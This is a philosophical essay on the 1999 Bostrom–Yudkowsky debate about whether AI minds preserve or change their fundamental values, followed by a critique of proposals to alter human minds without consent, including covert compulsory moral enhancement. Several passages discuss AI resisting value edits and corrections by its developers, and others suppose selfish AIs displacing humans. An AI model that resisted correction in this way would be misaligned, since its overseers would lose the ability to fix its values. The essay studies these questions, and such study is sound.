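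A slightly smarter robot, RatioBotII, has another module that looks more than ten moves ahead and chooses useful subgoals. The robot pursues these subgoals only because of what they lead to. Its fundamental values are the ones in the list, which it uses to judge everything else.

Suppose, as an extension of Bostrom's example, that RatioBot can edit its list. The robot can paint one tile per move, and its list gives a state one point for each red tile and nothing for blue ones. Someone offers it an edit that takes no time and would swap the scores for the two colours.

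| Robot's decision | Tiles it then paints | Points by its present list | Points by the edited list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the edit | 10 red | 10 | 0 |
| Accept the edit | 10 blue | 0 | 10 |

The robot refuses the edit because it scores both futures by its present list of values. After the edit, it would be perfectly satisfied with its blue tiles, but that satisfaction earns no points on the present list.

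This result depends on how the robot plans. It has to predict that the edit would change its later behaviour. A planner that failed to predict this might consider accepting the edit and then painting ten tiles red anyway, give this plan 10 points, and have no reason to refuse. The robot also has to judge the future by its present list. If it used whichever list it would have at the time, it would accept an edit that gave every state a thousand points.

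Bostrom's claim therefore holds for a mind that foresees the effects of changing its values and judges them by its current values. A superintelligence would probably plan this way, since a mind that didn't would keep spoiling its own plans. But this is a prediction about how such a mind would work, and it does not follow from the meaning of "fundamental value".

### A reward for having different values

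On 28 February, Bostrom wrote that people do not deliberately change their fundamental values "except in the mind-scan situation". He mentioned this exception again on 1 and 3 March, each time without explaining it. The name suggests a case in which others can read a mind and will reward it for having certain values.

Suppose a visitor can scan RatioBot's list and promises to paint 25 tiles red if the scan shows that the robot prefers blue. The robot cannot fake the preference, because the scan reads the list itself. If it refuses the edit, it will paint ten tiles red, worth 10 by its present list. If it accepts, it will paint ten tiles blue but the visitor will add 25 red ones, worth 25 by the same list. So it should accept. If it doubts her promise, it should accept only if it thinks she is more than 40% likely to keep it, because 0.4 × 25 = 10.

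The robot cannot plan to collect the reward and then restore its old list, because by then it will prefer blue and will not want to change back.

In this case the robot gives up a value to serve that same value, so the exception fits Bostrom's reasoning, but it is still a problem for anyone relying on that reasoning for safety. A mind that respects human rights might let someone remove this respect in return for a credible promise to protect a million people, though it might not be consenting freely. A mind might also care directly about what values it has. If it wanted above all to share its friends' values, it would have a reason to change its other values whenever it changed friends.

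### Yudkowsky's argument from uncertainty

Yudkowsky denied that a mind can judge a change only by its original values. On 23 February he wrote that he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct. Evolution had produced the instinct because it helped his ancestors reproduce, so it was unlikely to match the right thing to do, if there is one. He wrote that choice depends on differences in how desirable the outcomes are, as a heat engine depends on differences in temperature. If people knew that all outcomes were equally good, they could give a mind any goals they liked, but nobody knows this.

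The next day, Yudkowsky set out a derivation for a mind that starts with no goals at all. Let p be the probability that at least one goal has real value, and let V(A) be how much real value action A would produce if so. If no goal has real value, every action is worth zero. The expected value of A is then:

p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A)

The possibility that nothing matters does not affect which action the mind should choose, because every action is worth zero if nothing matters. Suppose that if something does matter, action A is worth 50 and action B is worth 20. If the probability p that something matters is 1%, their expected values are 0.5 and 0.2. If p is 90%, they are 45 and 18. The mind should choose A either way, so as long as p is above zero, it can act as if something matters without having to believe that anything does.

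The mind still does not know which goal has value. Yudkowsky relied here on rules of thumb that apply to any goal, such as the rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. A mind with this rule would start thinking about the unknown goal even though nobody had given it a goal.

Yudkowsky expected the same reasoning to affect a mind that did have starting goals. If programmers give an AI the goal of making humans happy, the AI also learns that its programmers put the goal there, and it will then work out for itself how much human happiness matters. He thought it would probably conclude that human happiness is good, but would almost certainly give it a slightly different priority from the one its programmers chose.

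#### Which goal, and why care?

Bostrom made two objections on 25 February. If the mind knows nothing about objective value, searching for it might be the worst thing the mind could do. And if the search is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, its expected value is zero and the mind has no reason to begin. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that joy is more likely to be good than pain, and that greater intelligence is more likely to lead to the best future. He acknowledged that the mind would need some knowledge before it could make particular choices. But it is unclear how a mind without values would learn that joy is probably good. If it takes human opinion as evidence, its builders have already influenced what it will value.

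Bostrom's other objection is stronger. He held that rational agents maximise expected utility as their present preferences define it. Someone who would rather play the video game Duke Nukem than search for objective values is not irrational if they have considered the long-term consequences. Similarly, RatioBot might become certain that blue tiles have real value, store this as a fact, and keep painting tiles red, because real value earns no points on its list. Yudkowsky's derivation works only for a mind that already wants to do whatever has real value.

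On 24 February, Bostrom had suggested that if there is an "objective morality", the new minds should discover it and change their fundamental values accordingly, whatever defaults they started with. This was not entirely consistent with his argument of the following day, which implied that they would do so only if they already cared about objective morality. Perhaps he was granting Yudkowsky's assumptions to reach an agreement.

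#### A missing possibility

A month later, Fabulich (1999) objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that the derivation considers only objective value and no value at all, when some goals might have value for one agent and for nobody else. Suppose there is a 10% chance that value is objective, a 50% chance that it is only subjective, and a 40% chance that nothing matters. The table compares two actions from one person's point of view.

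| Action | If value is objective (10%) | If value is subjective (50%) | If nothing matters (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −20 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Action A is better if value is objective, but this person should choose B. Fabulich's own example was an AI that breaks a person down for spare parts. If value is subjective, the AI could be right to welcome this and the person right to oppose it.

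Yudkowsky could count subjective value as a kind of real value and keep his formula. But V(A) would differ from one agent to another, and he could no longer conclude that minds with different starting goals would all arrive at the same goals.

### Goals that a mind holds for reasons

Later on 25 February, Yudkowsky argued that a mind needs no initial goals even if morality is subjective. Its choices would come from its knowledge and rules of thumb, and would change as these improved, though perhaps only "in the third decimal place". He called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera" and suspected that superintelligences would have no separate goal system.

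Bostrom replied on 27 February that intelligent behaviour is by definition purposeful, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals, though it need not have emotions. A military commander can defeat an enemy without feeling anything, but he has to know what outcome he is trying to achieve. Bostrom was right that an agent needs some way of ranking outcomes, but the ranking need not be a separate part of the mind, like RatioBot's list, that can stay the same while the rest of the mind changes.

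Yudkowsky distinguished "Arbitrary" goals, which programmers impose at the start, from "Interim" goals, which a mind derives from what it knows. To make an AI cautious about altering itself, programmers could forbid it to change certain parts of its code and add more code to watch for violations. Or they could explain that a failed alteration might shut it down, and that a mistaken change to its goals might cause an unlimited catastrophe. An AI that understood the explanation could also recognise dangers that the programmers had not foreseen.

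Yudkowsky thought that protecting Arbitrary goals required adding one coercion after another, whereas one could protect Interim goals by explaining them in more detail. He feared that a conflict between the two kinds could even drive an AI insane.

The contrast is useful for goals such as caution, but less so for fundamental values. Telling an AI that a mistake would cause a catastrophe will make it careful only if it wants to avoid catastrophes. Its programmers can explain why it should want that, but any explanation has to appeal to something else the AI cares about, and eventually they will run out of explanations. An imposed value also doesn't always need coercion to protect it. RatioBot's programmers gave it the list without any reasons, and it still refused the edit.

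In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 March, Brown described the mind Yudkowsky hoped to build as a pure reasoning engine that only data and rational argument could convince. Brown reasoned that because nobody can prove a system of basic moral axioms, the mind would treat any that its builders supplied as a "temporary working hypothesis". Yudkowsky preferred to say that the mind would have desires and preferences in the form of rational thoughts, but he did not dispute Brown's conclusion. Such a mind would be less likely than Bostrom's to keep the values it was given.

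### Drift

A mind's values might also change without the mind deciding to change them. On 25 February, Brown gave the example of an AI with the directive "harming humans is wrong". The AI could conclude from this that it is wrong to harm sentient life, and then that it is wrong to harm any living thing. It might end up believing that killing a cow is morally equivalent to killing a human. If its programming also allowed force to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Brown did not think this outcome likely, but it illustrated why he considered complex minds so hard to predict.

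Bostrom answered that builders could easily prevent this by also giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. He had made a similar argument in an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, who had asked him to define "human" and warned that a rigid definition might condemn people to live for unimaginably many years while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out how people meant a moral system to apply to particular cases. He also suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision.

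His suggestion would stop the AI in Brown's example, because its creators plainly did not intend it to bomb restaurants. It would help less in cases the creators never considered. If they wrote "human" without thinking about uploads, they had no intention about whether uploads count, and the AI would have to guess what they would have said. Brown pointed out on 26 February that even people who share a philosophy often argue bitterly about what it implies in practice.

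Brown expected minds to change their values for the same reasons thoughtful people do. Anyone who examines their fundamental values finds conflicts and ambiguities, and anyone in a changing world meets situations nobody has thought of before. He guessed that major changes might take human-equivalent AIs thousands of years, but posthumans would live hundreds or thousands of times faster. At a thousand times the speed, 3,000 years of moral change would take three years.

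Bostrom replied that a mind which changes how it applies a value has changed only its opinion about how best to serve that value, not the value itself. That is true of a doctor who stops prescribing a drug after learning that it harms patients, but it is less clear for the AI that came to value cows as much as humans. A mind's builders cannot describe every possible situation, so they can't specify respect for human rights as a complete list like RatioBot's, and the mind has to fill in the rest. After enough filling in, there may be no fact about whether it still has its original value.

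#### Copying errors

Brown also expected a mind to rewrite its own software and eventually make decisions by methods completely alien to ours. He thought its values might not carry over to the new methods. Bostrom asked by what standard the mind would be improving its goal system, and said he did not count new decision-making methods as a change in fundamental values.

The same value can exist in different software, but each time a mind rewrites its software, it might introduce an error. If a value had a 99.9% chance of surviving each rewrite intact, it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them. The mind would not want this, so it would presumably check its work, and a superintelligence might check extremely well. Bostrom's argument gives us reason to expect the mind to try to preserve its values, but doesn't guarantee that it would succeed.

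#### Selection among many minds

The values of a population can change even if every mind in it keeps its own values and passes them on unchanged. Suppose 99 minds spend some of their resources on helping humans, and one is entirely selfish. If the considerate minds increase by half in each generation and the selfish ones double, the selfish minds are in the majority after 16 generations.

Bostrom raised this possibility on 28 February, in response to Brown's claim that people have no right to expect more than a morality to which human values naturally lead. He wrote that if selection produced selfish AIs that exterminated humans and took their resources, people certainly had a right to expect more. Yudkowsky asked who would be "dumb enough" to create an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete with its own children. Bostrom suspected many people would, and added that such AIs could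 evolve even if nobody did, as long as AIs varied in ways their offspring inherited. Yudkowsky concluded on 2 March that he would have to create his AI first, early enough that nobody could afford to let it reproduce.

They also disagreed about whether a change in values would be a loss. Yudkowsky would not accept the destruction of humanity by selfish, badly programmed minds less intelligent than humans, but he was content to let minds more intelligent than humans judge for themselves. He said he would still oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, though he thought a mind intelligent enough to be sure it was not making a horrible mistake could succeed anyway. Bostrom did not want more intelligent minds to wipe him out either.

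### Religious conversion

The participants had no superintelligence to study, so they used humans as examples. Yudkowsky wrote on 28 February that humans switch fundamental values "all the time", for example whenever someone changes religion. He said his own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to "do what is right". When Brown said he would not abandon the foundation of his morality overnight, Yudkowsky replied that his own entire moral system had twice collapsed and rebuilt itself within five seconds, each time after he read a single sentence.

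Bostrom gave three replies on 1 March:

1. He had always allowed that fundamental values can change in ways that are not rational choices. Puberty may change what someone values, but nobody decides on this after weighing the reasons.

2. People can be wrong about which of their values are fundamental. He thought that ideological values are often more like a person's "official policies" than their real motives, since few people would suffer torment and death for the values they profess.

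3. People sometimes discover that two values they considered fundamental conflict. They then have to decide how much weight to give each, which shows that neither was truly fundamental on its own.

Yudkowsky asked why the third of these would not happen to one of Bostrom's AIs. Bostrom conceded on 3 March that it might happen to a human-level AI unless its values were very clear and unambiguous, and said this was a reason to be on guard.

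Yudkowsky also gave the example of someone brought up with New Age beliefs who becomes an agnostic, and suggested that this was a rational change. Bostrom answered that believing in the healing powers of crystals is a factual mistake, so a person who gives up that belief has not changed a value. Yudkowsky objected that Bostrom was fitting the facts to the theory. In his view, New Agers believe in crystals because they associate them with a new age of warmth, love and kindness, not because they have misread the evidence.

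Each description fits some conversions. A woman who fasts only to please God, and stops when she no longer believes in him, has changed her opinion about the facts. A man who leaves his church might stop caring about strangers' suffering even though his beliefs about their suffering have not changed. He has lost a value, but it is hard to say whether he chose this rationally.

Yudkowsky explained such changes more generally by distinguishing desires, which are innate and do not change, from purposes, which can easily override them. A purpose is a proposition about what one ought to do, so a person can reject it when its justification fails. Most people learn their purposes in childhood together with a set of supposed facts, and if someone refutes enough of those facts, they may abandon the purposes too. Bostrom agreed on 4 March that the human mind does not work like RatioBot. But when Yudkowsky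 asked whether Bostrom's own fundamental values were true, Bostrom said he did not understand the question. If values can be true or false, a mind that learns more may have a reason to replace them; otherwise, learning more will only change how it pursues them.

### The meaning of "fundamental"

By 2 March Yudkowsky suspected that Bostrom would not let anything count against his claim. He asked whether fundamental values were simply "whatever values don't change", and asserted that no part of a mind is both unchanging and given the highest priority in choosing goals.

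Bostrom answered that fundamental values can change, either through events such as puberty or rationally in the mind-scan case. The RatioBot example supports this, because the robot's list is fundamental by virtue of its role in the robot's decisions. If a programmer rewrote the list, the new numbers would be just as fundamental as the old ones.

Bostrom's replies about people were harder to test. Yudkowsky imagined that a "Power", the list's term for a vastly superhuman being, appeared and told Bostrom that all Powers shared his exact values except for being "blissful". He asked whether Bostrom would change his values or cover his ears. Bostrom said that he might conclude he had misdescribed what he had in mind. This is reasonable, since he had already admitted that he did not know exactly what his fundamental values were and had discovered them only gradually. But if he can redescribe every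 deliberate change of values as the correction of a mistake, no human example could refute him.

Yudkowsky's own fundamental value, "do what is right", had a similar weakness. Bostrom called it entirely vacuous because it sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do". Yudkowsky answered that he would stop trying to bring about a singularity if he thought it was wrong, so doing right had to be the higher goal. That goal has some content if there are moral facts to discover. Otherwise it gives him no guidance, and it has lasted only because it is compatible with almost any change of mind.

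Yudkowsky's answer also supports Bostrom's second reply, because it implies that bringing about a singularity was never one of his fundamental values, although he had listed it as one. But Yudkowsky had already seen how this could count against Bostrom. If the values that people give up were never fundamental, then an AI's goal of making people happy may not be fundamental either.

The dispute resembles one about permanent ink. A shop can define permanent ink as ink that never washes out, but a customer still needs to know whether the ink in a particular bottle is permanent. Bostrom had written on 24 February that people "need have nothing to fear" as long as builders make sure a superintelligence has respect for human rights as a fundamental value. Most of the difficulty lies in making sure, because a builder would have to know that the mind wants to respect human rights for its own sake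 and is not merely behaving as though it does.

Bostrom ended more cautiously than he began. Yudkowsky insisted on 3 March that any goals people program into an AI will be wrong, and that the AI will eventually replace those goals whatever people do to prevent it. Bostrom replied that Moravec and others disagreed, and that he considered the question open. He felt that if people were careful enough, they could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to attack and exterminate them.

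### After the thread

In September 1999, den Otter again recommended uploading because people might be unable to control how an AI develops. Yudkowsky replied that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motivations while becoming a Power, people could use "the same pattern" to create a reliably benevolent Power. This is a good argument against preferring uploads on the grounds that their values will last. And if Yudkowsky was right that values cannot last, den Otter could not expect his own to survive uploading and enhancement.

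Yudkowsky soon gave the builder a much larger role. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats it as an open question whether an AI will be benevolent or malevolent, and describes the design features needed to make it benevolent. A mind that was certain to find the right goals whatever it started with would not need such features. By 2004 he thought that a well-specified part of a goal system must be kept constant while the system modifies itself, and that doing so was relatively straightforward in theory. Five years earlier he had called an absolutely constant goal system a chimera. He had moved a long way towards Bostrom's belief that builders can choose values that will last, although he now saw this as a technical problem they had to solve.

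Language models, the most capable AI systems so far, show that a mind can be very different from RatioBot. Their developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it produces the kinds of answers they want, rather than writing a list of values and attaching a planner to it. Even if they write down the values they are aiming for, no separate part of the finished model contains them. When Ong and colleagues strengthened one behaviour in small models, many others usually changed as well, which would be surprising if each were a separate entry in a list.

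A trained model may therefore have no fundamental values in Bostrom's sense. It might give honest answers because training made such answers likely in familiar situations, without wanting honesty for its own sake or using it to judge its other aims. Such a model would have no reason to protect its honesty from an edit, and its honesty might not carry over to situations unlike those in its training. If a model did come to base its plans on a fundamental value, Bostrom's argument would apply, even if the developers had instilled the wrong value and wanted to correct it.

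## Rewriting an existing mind without its consent

If a mind protects its values, anyone who wants to change them has to persuade it or override it. In 1999 Bostrom and Lorrey agreed that nobody may override the mind of an existing person. Bostrom told Brown that if people do not want to be transformed, "then you have no right to transform them". Lorrey wrote soon afterwards that altering existing beings against their will "is obviously against extropy".

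Neither Bostrom nor Lorrey argued for this rule at length. Bostrom remarked in brackets that he was skipping some subtleties, and Lorrey relied on a creed that many people do not share. There are at least four arguments for the rule, based on people's rights, whether the altered person survives, the risk of mistakes and the danger of unlimited power. They don't all rule out the same changes. For instance, someone who objects to alteration only because it might be a mistake has no objection to a change that is certain to be right.

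### The right to govern one's own mind

Suppose a woman is stingy. Her neighbours may tell her so or stop inviting her to dinner, but it would be wrong for them to put a drug in her tea that makes her generous, even if the drug is harmless and everyone would like her better. One explanation is that her mind is hers to govern, including which values to keep, so anyone who changes them without asking has taken a decision that belonged to her. This argument applies whether or not the new values are better.

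Lorrey's slogan for the idea was that freedom "means the right to be stupid". He thought people could learn true wisdom only if everyone had that right. Den Otter answered that other people's stupidities, especially in religion and politics, will eventually affect your life too. Most legal systems take the same view of serious dangers, and let states lock up violent offenders, quarantine people with dangerous infections and allow psychiatrists to treat some patients who refuse treatment. If people's authority over their own lives has these limits, their authority over their own minds might have limits too.

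Douglas has applied this reasoning to offenders. He argues that committing a crime might make someone morally liable to certain medical treatments aimed at rehabilitation, just as it makes them liable to imprisonment, and that a right to bodily integrity does not rule this out. He also defends a right against mental interference, as in the case of Lucien and his housemate. The two positions are compatible if people can forfeit part of a right by committing a crime.

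Suppose a court orders a man who has attacked several strangers to take a drug that dampens his rage for a year. The alternative is ten years in prison, which might change him more, and for the worse. It is hard to see why imprisoning him would respect him if giving him the drug would not.

But these practices have limits. Defending others justifies only what is necessary to stop a threat, which may include dampening the man's rage but not making him love his government. Compulsory psychiatric treatment normally aims to restore a patient's judgement. A doctor who treats a man convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him wants him to be able to weigh the evidence again, and should not try to influence what he then concludes about politics or God. And only people who have committed crimes are liable to punishment. The right to govern one's own mind therefore has exceptions, but those modelled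 on punishment and treatment would not cover altering a whole population.

### Whether the altered person survives

Lorrey thought that an AI with hardwired moral directives "could not conceive that it would be the same being" without them. If the same is true of people and their fundamental values, a government that replaced a dissident's values would kill him and put somebody else in his body, as well as violating his rights.

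Ordinary experience is evidence against the view that changing a person's values ends that person. People still exist after puberty or a religious conversion changes what they value, and Yudkowsky could remember both times his own moral system collapsed.

Parfit's account of personal identity, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), explains how someone can survive so much change. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected if there are direct links between them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention and the act that fulfils it, or a desire that persists. The connection is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. A woman of seventy may share few values with the girl she was at ten, but she is psychologically continuous with that girl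 because she was strongly connected to herself from each day to the next.

An editor who swapped one of her fundamental values overnight would leave her memories, skills, friendships and most of her desires in place. Far more than half the links would remain, so on Parfit's account she would survive. An editor who replaced nearly everything at once would break the chain, but one who replaced just as much over twenty years could avoid breaking it. This argument would therefore rule out fast rewriting but not slow rewriting, although the victim has reason to object to both.

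Counting links also gives them all equal weight. A father may care more about his love for his children than about ten thousand memories of breakfast. Parfit thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees, which allows the more modest claim that if someone removes the father's love for his children, he is still alive but has lost much of what he would have wanted to survive for.

Puberty and conversion give us reason to think that people can survive a change of values, but that doesn't make it acceptable for others to impose one, just as the fact that people die of natural causes doesn't excuse murder.

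### Mistakes that nobody is left to notice

On 24 February 1999 den Otter wrote that, given the damage religion had done, he would have no problem with a law against indoctrinating children in anything except rationalism and critical thought. Harvey Newstrom, another list member, replied that religious zealots want the same kind of law for their own beliefs. He thought such a position was dangerous whether the view behind it was right or wrong.

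Den Otter saw a difference: "We can scientifically prove that we're right". Yudkowsky replied sarcastically that he had never heard religious zealots claim they could prove anything. The fools had argued only that their view was probably right and better than any alternative, he wrote, when everyone knows that one must be absolutely certain before imposing one's views on everybody else. With the same sarcasm, he congratulated den Otter on seeing that the Spanish Inquisition had nothing to do with people's belief that they were right.

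Den Otter was proposing a law about teaching, which is much milder than rewriting anyone's mind. Lorrey pointed out in the same exchange that parents get some leeway because ignorance "is always something which can be rectified". A child who is taught something false at home can later read a book that corrects it. But if a government in 1800 had been able to install in everybody, including women, its opinion that women should not vote, nobody would have campaigned against it.

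Even a careful government would risk giving its citizens mistaken values. If it is 95% sure of each of twenty values, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, one of them will be wrong. Rewriting its citizens would also leave no dissenters to find the mistake, as some eventually might if the government relied on persuasion.

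A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes of fact and logic, so the argument is much weaker when a change depends on facts and logic. It might know, for instance, exactly how a drug would affect someone's temper. Its advantage is less clear on questions of value, because there may be no moral facts for it to discover, and if there are, it might know them and not care. The people it proposes to alter could not tell whether either was true.

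A superintelligence could also keep a check on itself by leaving some people unaltered, or by saving a copy of each upload before editing it. These people and copies could still criticize the changes, but they would be a check only if someone had the power to act on their criticism. If the superintelligence were confident of its reasons for altering people, it could also present those reasons to them. If they understood the reasons and still refused, it would have to explain why their refusal was stubbornness and not a sign that it had missed something.

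### Power that nobody can take back

Bostrom found it reassuring that posthumans might pass on their values reliably. But if cruel people controlled the mechanism for doing this, it would pass on cruelty as reliably as kindness.

Tyrants have always depended on people who might stop obeying. Soldiers refuse to fire, officials leak documents, and an heir may turn out to disagree with his father. A ruler who could rewrite minds would have none of these problems. He could make any rule permanent by making everyone want to keep it, including the judges and soldiers who might have removed him. The power would therefore be dangerous even if its first holder used it well and every alteration so far had been correct, because nobody could take it away from a worse successor.

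A defender of alteration can reply that concentrated power is sometimes necessary. States keep armies because other states have them, and a government might need control over minds to stop a worse government from getting it first. One could also divide the power, for example by requiring ten officials to approve each alteration, but that would work only while nobody could alter the officials' own minds.

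The argument is also narrower than the rule that Bostrom and Lorrey accepted. A surgeon who secretly changes one patient's values gains no lasting power over society. Her act is wrong because of what it does to the patient, so the case against it has to rest on rights or on the harm of losing one's values.

### Moral enhancement against catastrophe

Bostrom himself came close to arguing for compulsion. He suggested that the law might require parents to correct certain genetic defects, because failing to do so would be like refusing to take a child with meningitis to a doctor. But transhumanists tend to deny that curing diseases differs morally from adding new abilities. Bostrom saw that this view seemed to make genetic augmentation mandatory too, which would interfere with parents' autonomy, and he left the problem unresolved.

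The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave a more urgent reason in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argue that humans can now wipe out life on Earth and that traditional moral education is probably not enough to stop them. They call for research into genetic and other biological ways to make people morally better, and for the use of these methods. They think technology increases the danger because it is easier to harm than to benefit. For example, hundreds of people may spend years building a library that one person with a match can burn down in an hour.

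The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield sets out how one gets from this danger to compulsion. Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, follows Persson and Savulescu in calling the outcome to avoid "ultimate harm", meaning that humanity dies out or that life becomes so bad that it is not worth living. The argument has three premises:

1. The cost of failing to prevent ultimate harm is indefinitely high.
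2. Moral enhancement is necessary to prevent it, since a single malicious person may soon be able to cause it.
3. The enhancement is safe and effective.

It follows, Crutchfield thinks, that everyone should have to undergo it. He admits that no existing method is safe and effective enough.

The first premise would justify too much. Crutchfield writes that a 50% chance of ultimate harm seems enough to trigger such a programme and a 0.1% chance seems too small. But if the harm is indefinitely great, a thousandth of it is indefinitely great too, so even a 0.1% chance would justify any programme, whatever it took from people. If the harm has a limit, one has to weigh it against what the programme takes from people. Vojin Rakić, who supports only voluntary moral enhancement, counts the loss of free will as itself a kind of ultimate harm.

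The second premise is also hard to satisfy. A programme that reached 99.99% of 8 billion people would miss 800,000, any one of whom might release the plague. Guarding laboratories and dangerous materials might work better against so few people, although Crutchfield doubts that a collection of such measures would be easier to put in place.

The philosopher John Harris, the proposal's most persistent critic, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable ways of making people better are the old ones, such as education and parental supervision, and methods that improve thinking in general. Persson and Savulescu reply that clever people can be dangerous, so improving intelligence without improving motives would add to the risk. Both sides have a point, because some wrongdoers reason badly and others reason very well about how to get what they want. Rakić's voluntary programme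 has a different weakness, in that the people most likely to volunteer are not the ones to worry about.

#### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson also imagined the God Machine, a computer that prevents atrocities without improving anyone's motives (*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, 2012). It predicts people's decisions and prevents decisions to commit atrocities. If a man is about to decide to poison a reservoir, the machine stops him from making the decision. He still hates the people who drink the water, and he can still choose to do almost anything else.

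*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* quotes a definition from Douglas under which a moral enhancement must give its recipient morally better motives. The God Machine does not meet that definition, but it is still mind control because it determines the man's choice by bypassing his judgement.

Harris objects to such devices because they take away what he calls the freedom to fall, after a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He holds that autonomy and virtue both require this freedom. His claim about virtue is the weaker one. The machine never interferes with a nurse who has never thought of killing a patient. She behaves as she would without it, so her decency is still her own. Only the people it stops lose the chance to do right on their own, and they were about to do something terrible.

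Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the restrictions. In an earlier passage, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they compared the machine to the criminal law, writing that people are already not free to commit serious crimes and that the machine would only make these crimes impossible. The philosopher David DeGrazia agrees that one should not exaggerate the value of freedom, because moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. Bronstein doubts that moral perfection is worth such a loss of autonomy.

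The comparison with the law leaves out that people can break a law, and sometimes should. In 1850, helping a slave escape was a federal crime in the United States. If the legislators who passed that law had owned a God Machine and put this crime on its list, nobody could even have decided to help. Savulescu and Persson would say that such a machine had the wrong list, and they would be right, but whoever writes the list could make the same mistake as those legislators.

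Robert Sparrow raises a related objection in *Better living through chemistry*, using the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. Sparrow argues that the God Machine could similarly make people unfree, even though it intervened only when they chose to act immorally. He accepts that moral enhancement might in theory be justified despite its threat to freedom, but he thinks people would be far more likely to use the technology for ill than for good.

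Persson and Savulescu face a further problem. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) points out that they now distinguish enhancements that ensure better conduct from those that only make people more motivated to be moral, a distinction they did not emphasise in 2008. They also hold that effective enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. As they say, a drug that only increased people's sympathy would leave them free to reason and choose. But some would still choose badly, which is not good enough if one person can destroy humanity. Only something like the God Machine offers a guarantee, and it does so by removing the freedom that ordinary enhancement preserves.

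#### Keeping it secret

Crutchfield (2019) argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. He imagines doctors giving it to children along with their scheduled vaccinations. Neither the children nor their parents would know, it would not appear in medical records, and only a few people would know the programme existed. The enhancement might also go into the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings.

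He treats the programme as a matter of public health and compares secret and open versions by the values that public health ethicists use:

| Value | Better version | Crutchfield's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Secret | Nobody can refuse it, so it reaches more people |
| Liberty | Secret | The state need not fine, exclude or imprison anyone for refusing |
| Equality and fairness | Secret | The rich cannot buy their way out, and doctors cannot opt out |
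| Autonomy | Secret | People more easily embrace their new motives as their own |
| Transparency | Open | People know what is happening |
| Solidarity | Open | People may join together to protest |
| Trust | Open, potentially | Discovery of a secret programme would undermine it |

The entry for liberty includes the penalties for refusing but not the loss of the ability to refuse. By this reasoning, a burglar who drugs a family respects their liberty more than one who threatens them with a knife. If a programme is open, people can campaign against it, challenge it in court or vote for a government that will end it, and the state has to answer them.

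Crutchfield's argument about autonomy depends on how the new motives seem to the person who has them. Someone who knows that a drug produced their compassion may have trouble regarding it as their own, while someone who does not know will have no such trouble. He concedes that the new capacities are not in fact the person's own, so secrecy protects a false belief about one's autonomy. By this reasoning, the better the deception, the more autonomous the victim would be. He also compares the drug's influence with everyday ones, citing a study in which people who found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a stranger's letter. But an afternoon's good mood is a much smaller change than a new character for life.

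Secrecy also makes mistakes much harder to find. Suppose the enhancement drug made one person in fifty so trusting that they gave their savings to swindlers. In an open programme, a doctor could compare people who had taken the drug with people who had not. In Crutchfield's programme, the doctor would have no record of who had received it and would have had it too. Crutchfield suggests that administrators who took the drug might be more motivated to keep the secret, which he counts as an advantage.

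*It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (Crutchfield, 2019) defends secret moral enhancement against Zambrano, who argued that it damages autonomy more than open enhancement does and fails the usual tests for restricting liberty in the name of public health. Crutchfield replies to the complaint that the programme is dishonest by saying that its deception is like a white lie compared with the risk of being honest.

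Crutchfield acknowledged in the original paper that if compulsory enhancement ought to be secret, and secret enhancement is unacceptable, then enhancement ought not to be compulsory. *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (Crutchfield 2021) nevertheless argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and secret. Many readers will be more confident that governments should not secretly drug children than they are in any of the three premises, and they can reasonably run his argument in reverse.

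### An offer from kindly aliens

These proposals are easier to criticize because fallible governments would do the altering. Yudkowsky posed a harder case in *Three Worlds Collide*, a 2009 science fiction story written to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct. In the story, a human spaceship meets two alien species at an exploding star. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die in their parents' stomachs. The Superhappies live for shared pleasure and cannot bear the suffering of the humans or the Babyeaters.

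In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, a Superhappy called the Lady 3rd proposes that all three species change their values until each finds the others acceptable.

| Species | What it gives up | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who become conscious only after the hunt |
| Humans | Physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of which they eat before these become conscious |
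| Superhappies | Their taste for simple pleasures only | The same extra infants, as well as art, humour and more complex pleasures |

The human ship's pilot rejects the offer, but a colleague quietly replies that he does not think refusing is an option. The Superhappies think perhaps fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and their ship can double in size every 35 hours. The human commander, Akon, still considers them very fair-minded and thinks they would probably have made the same offer if they had been the weaker side. He also notices that they are offering humans compensation, which the humans had not thought of offering the Babyeaters.

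#### Rights

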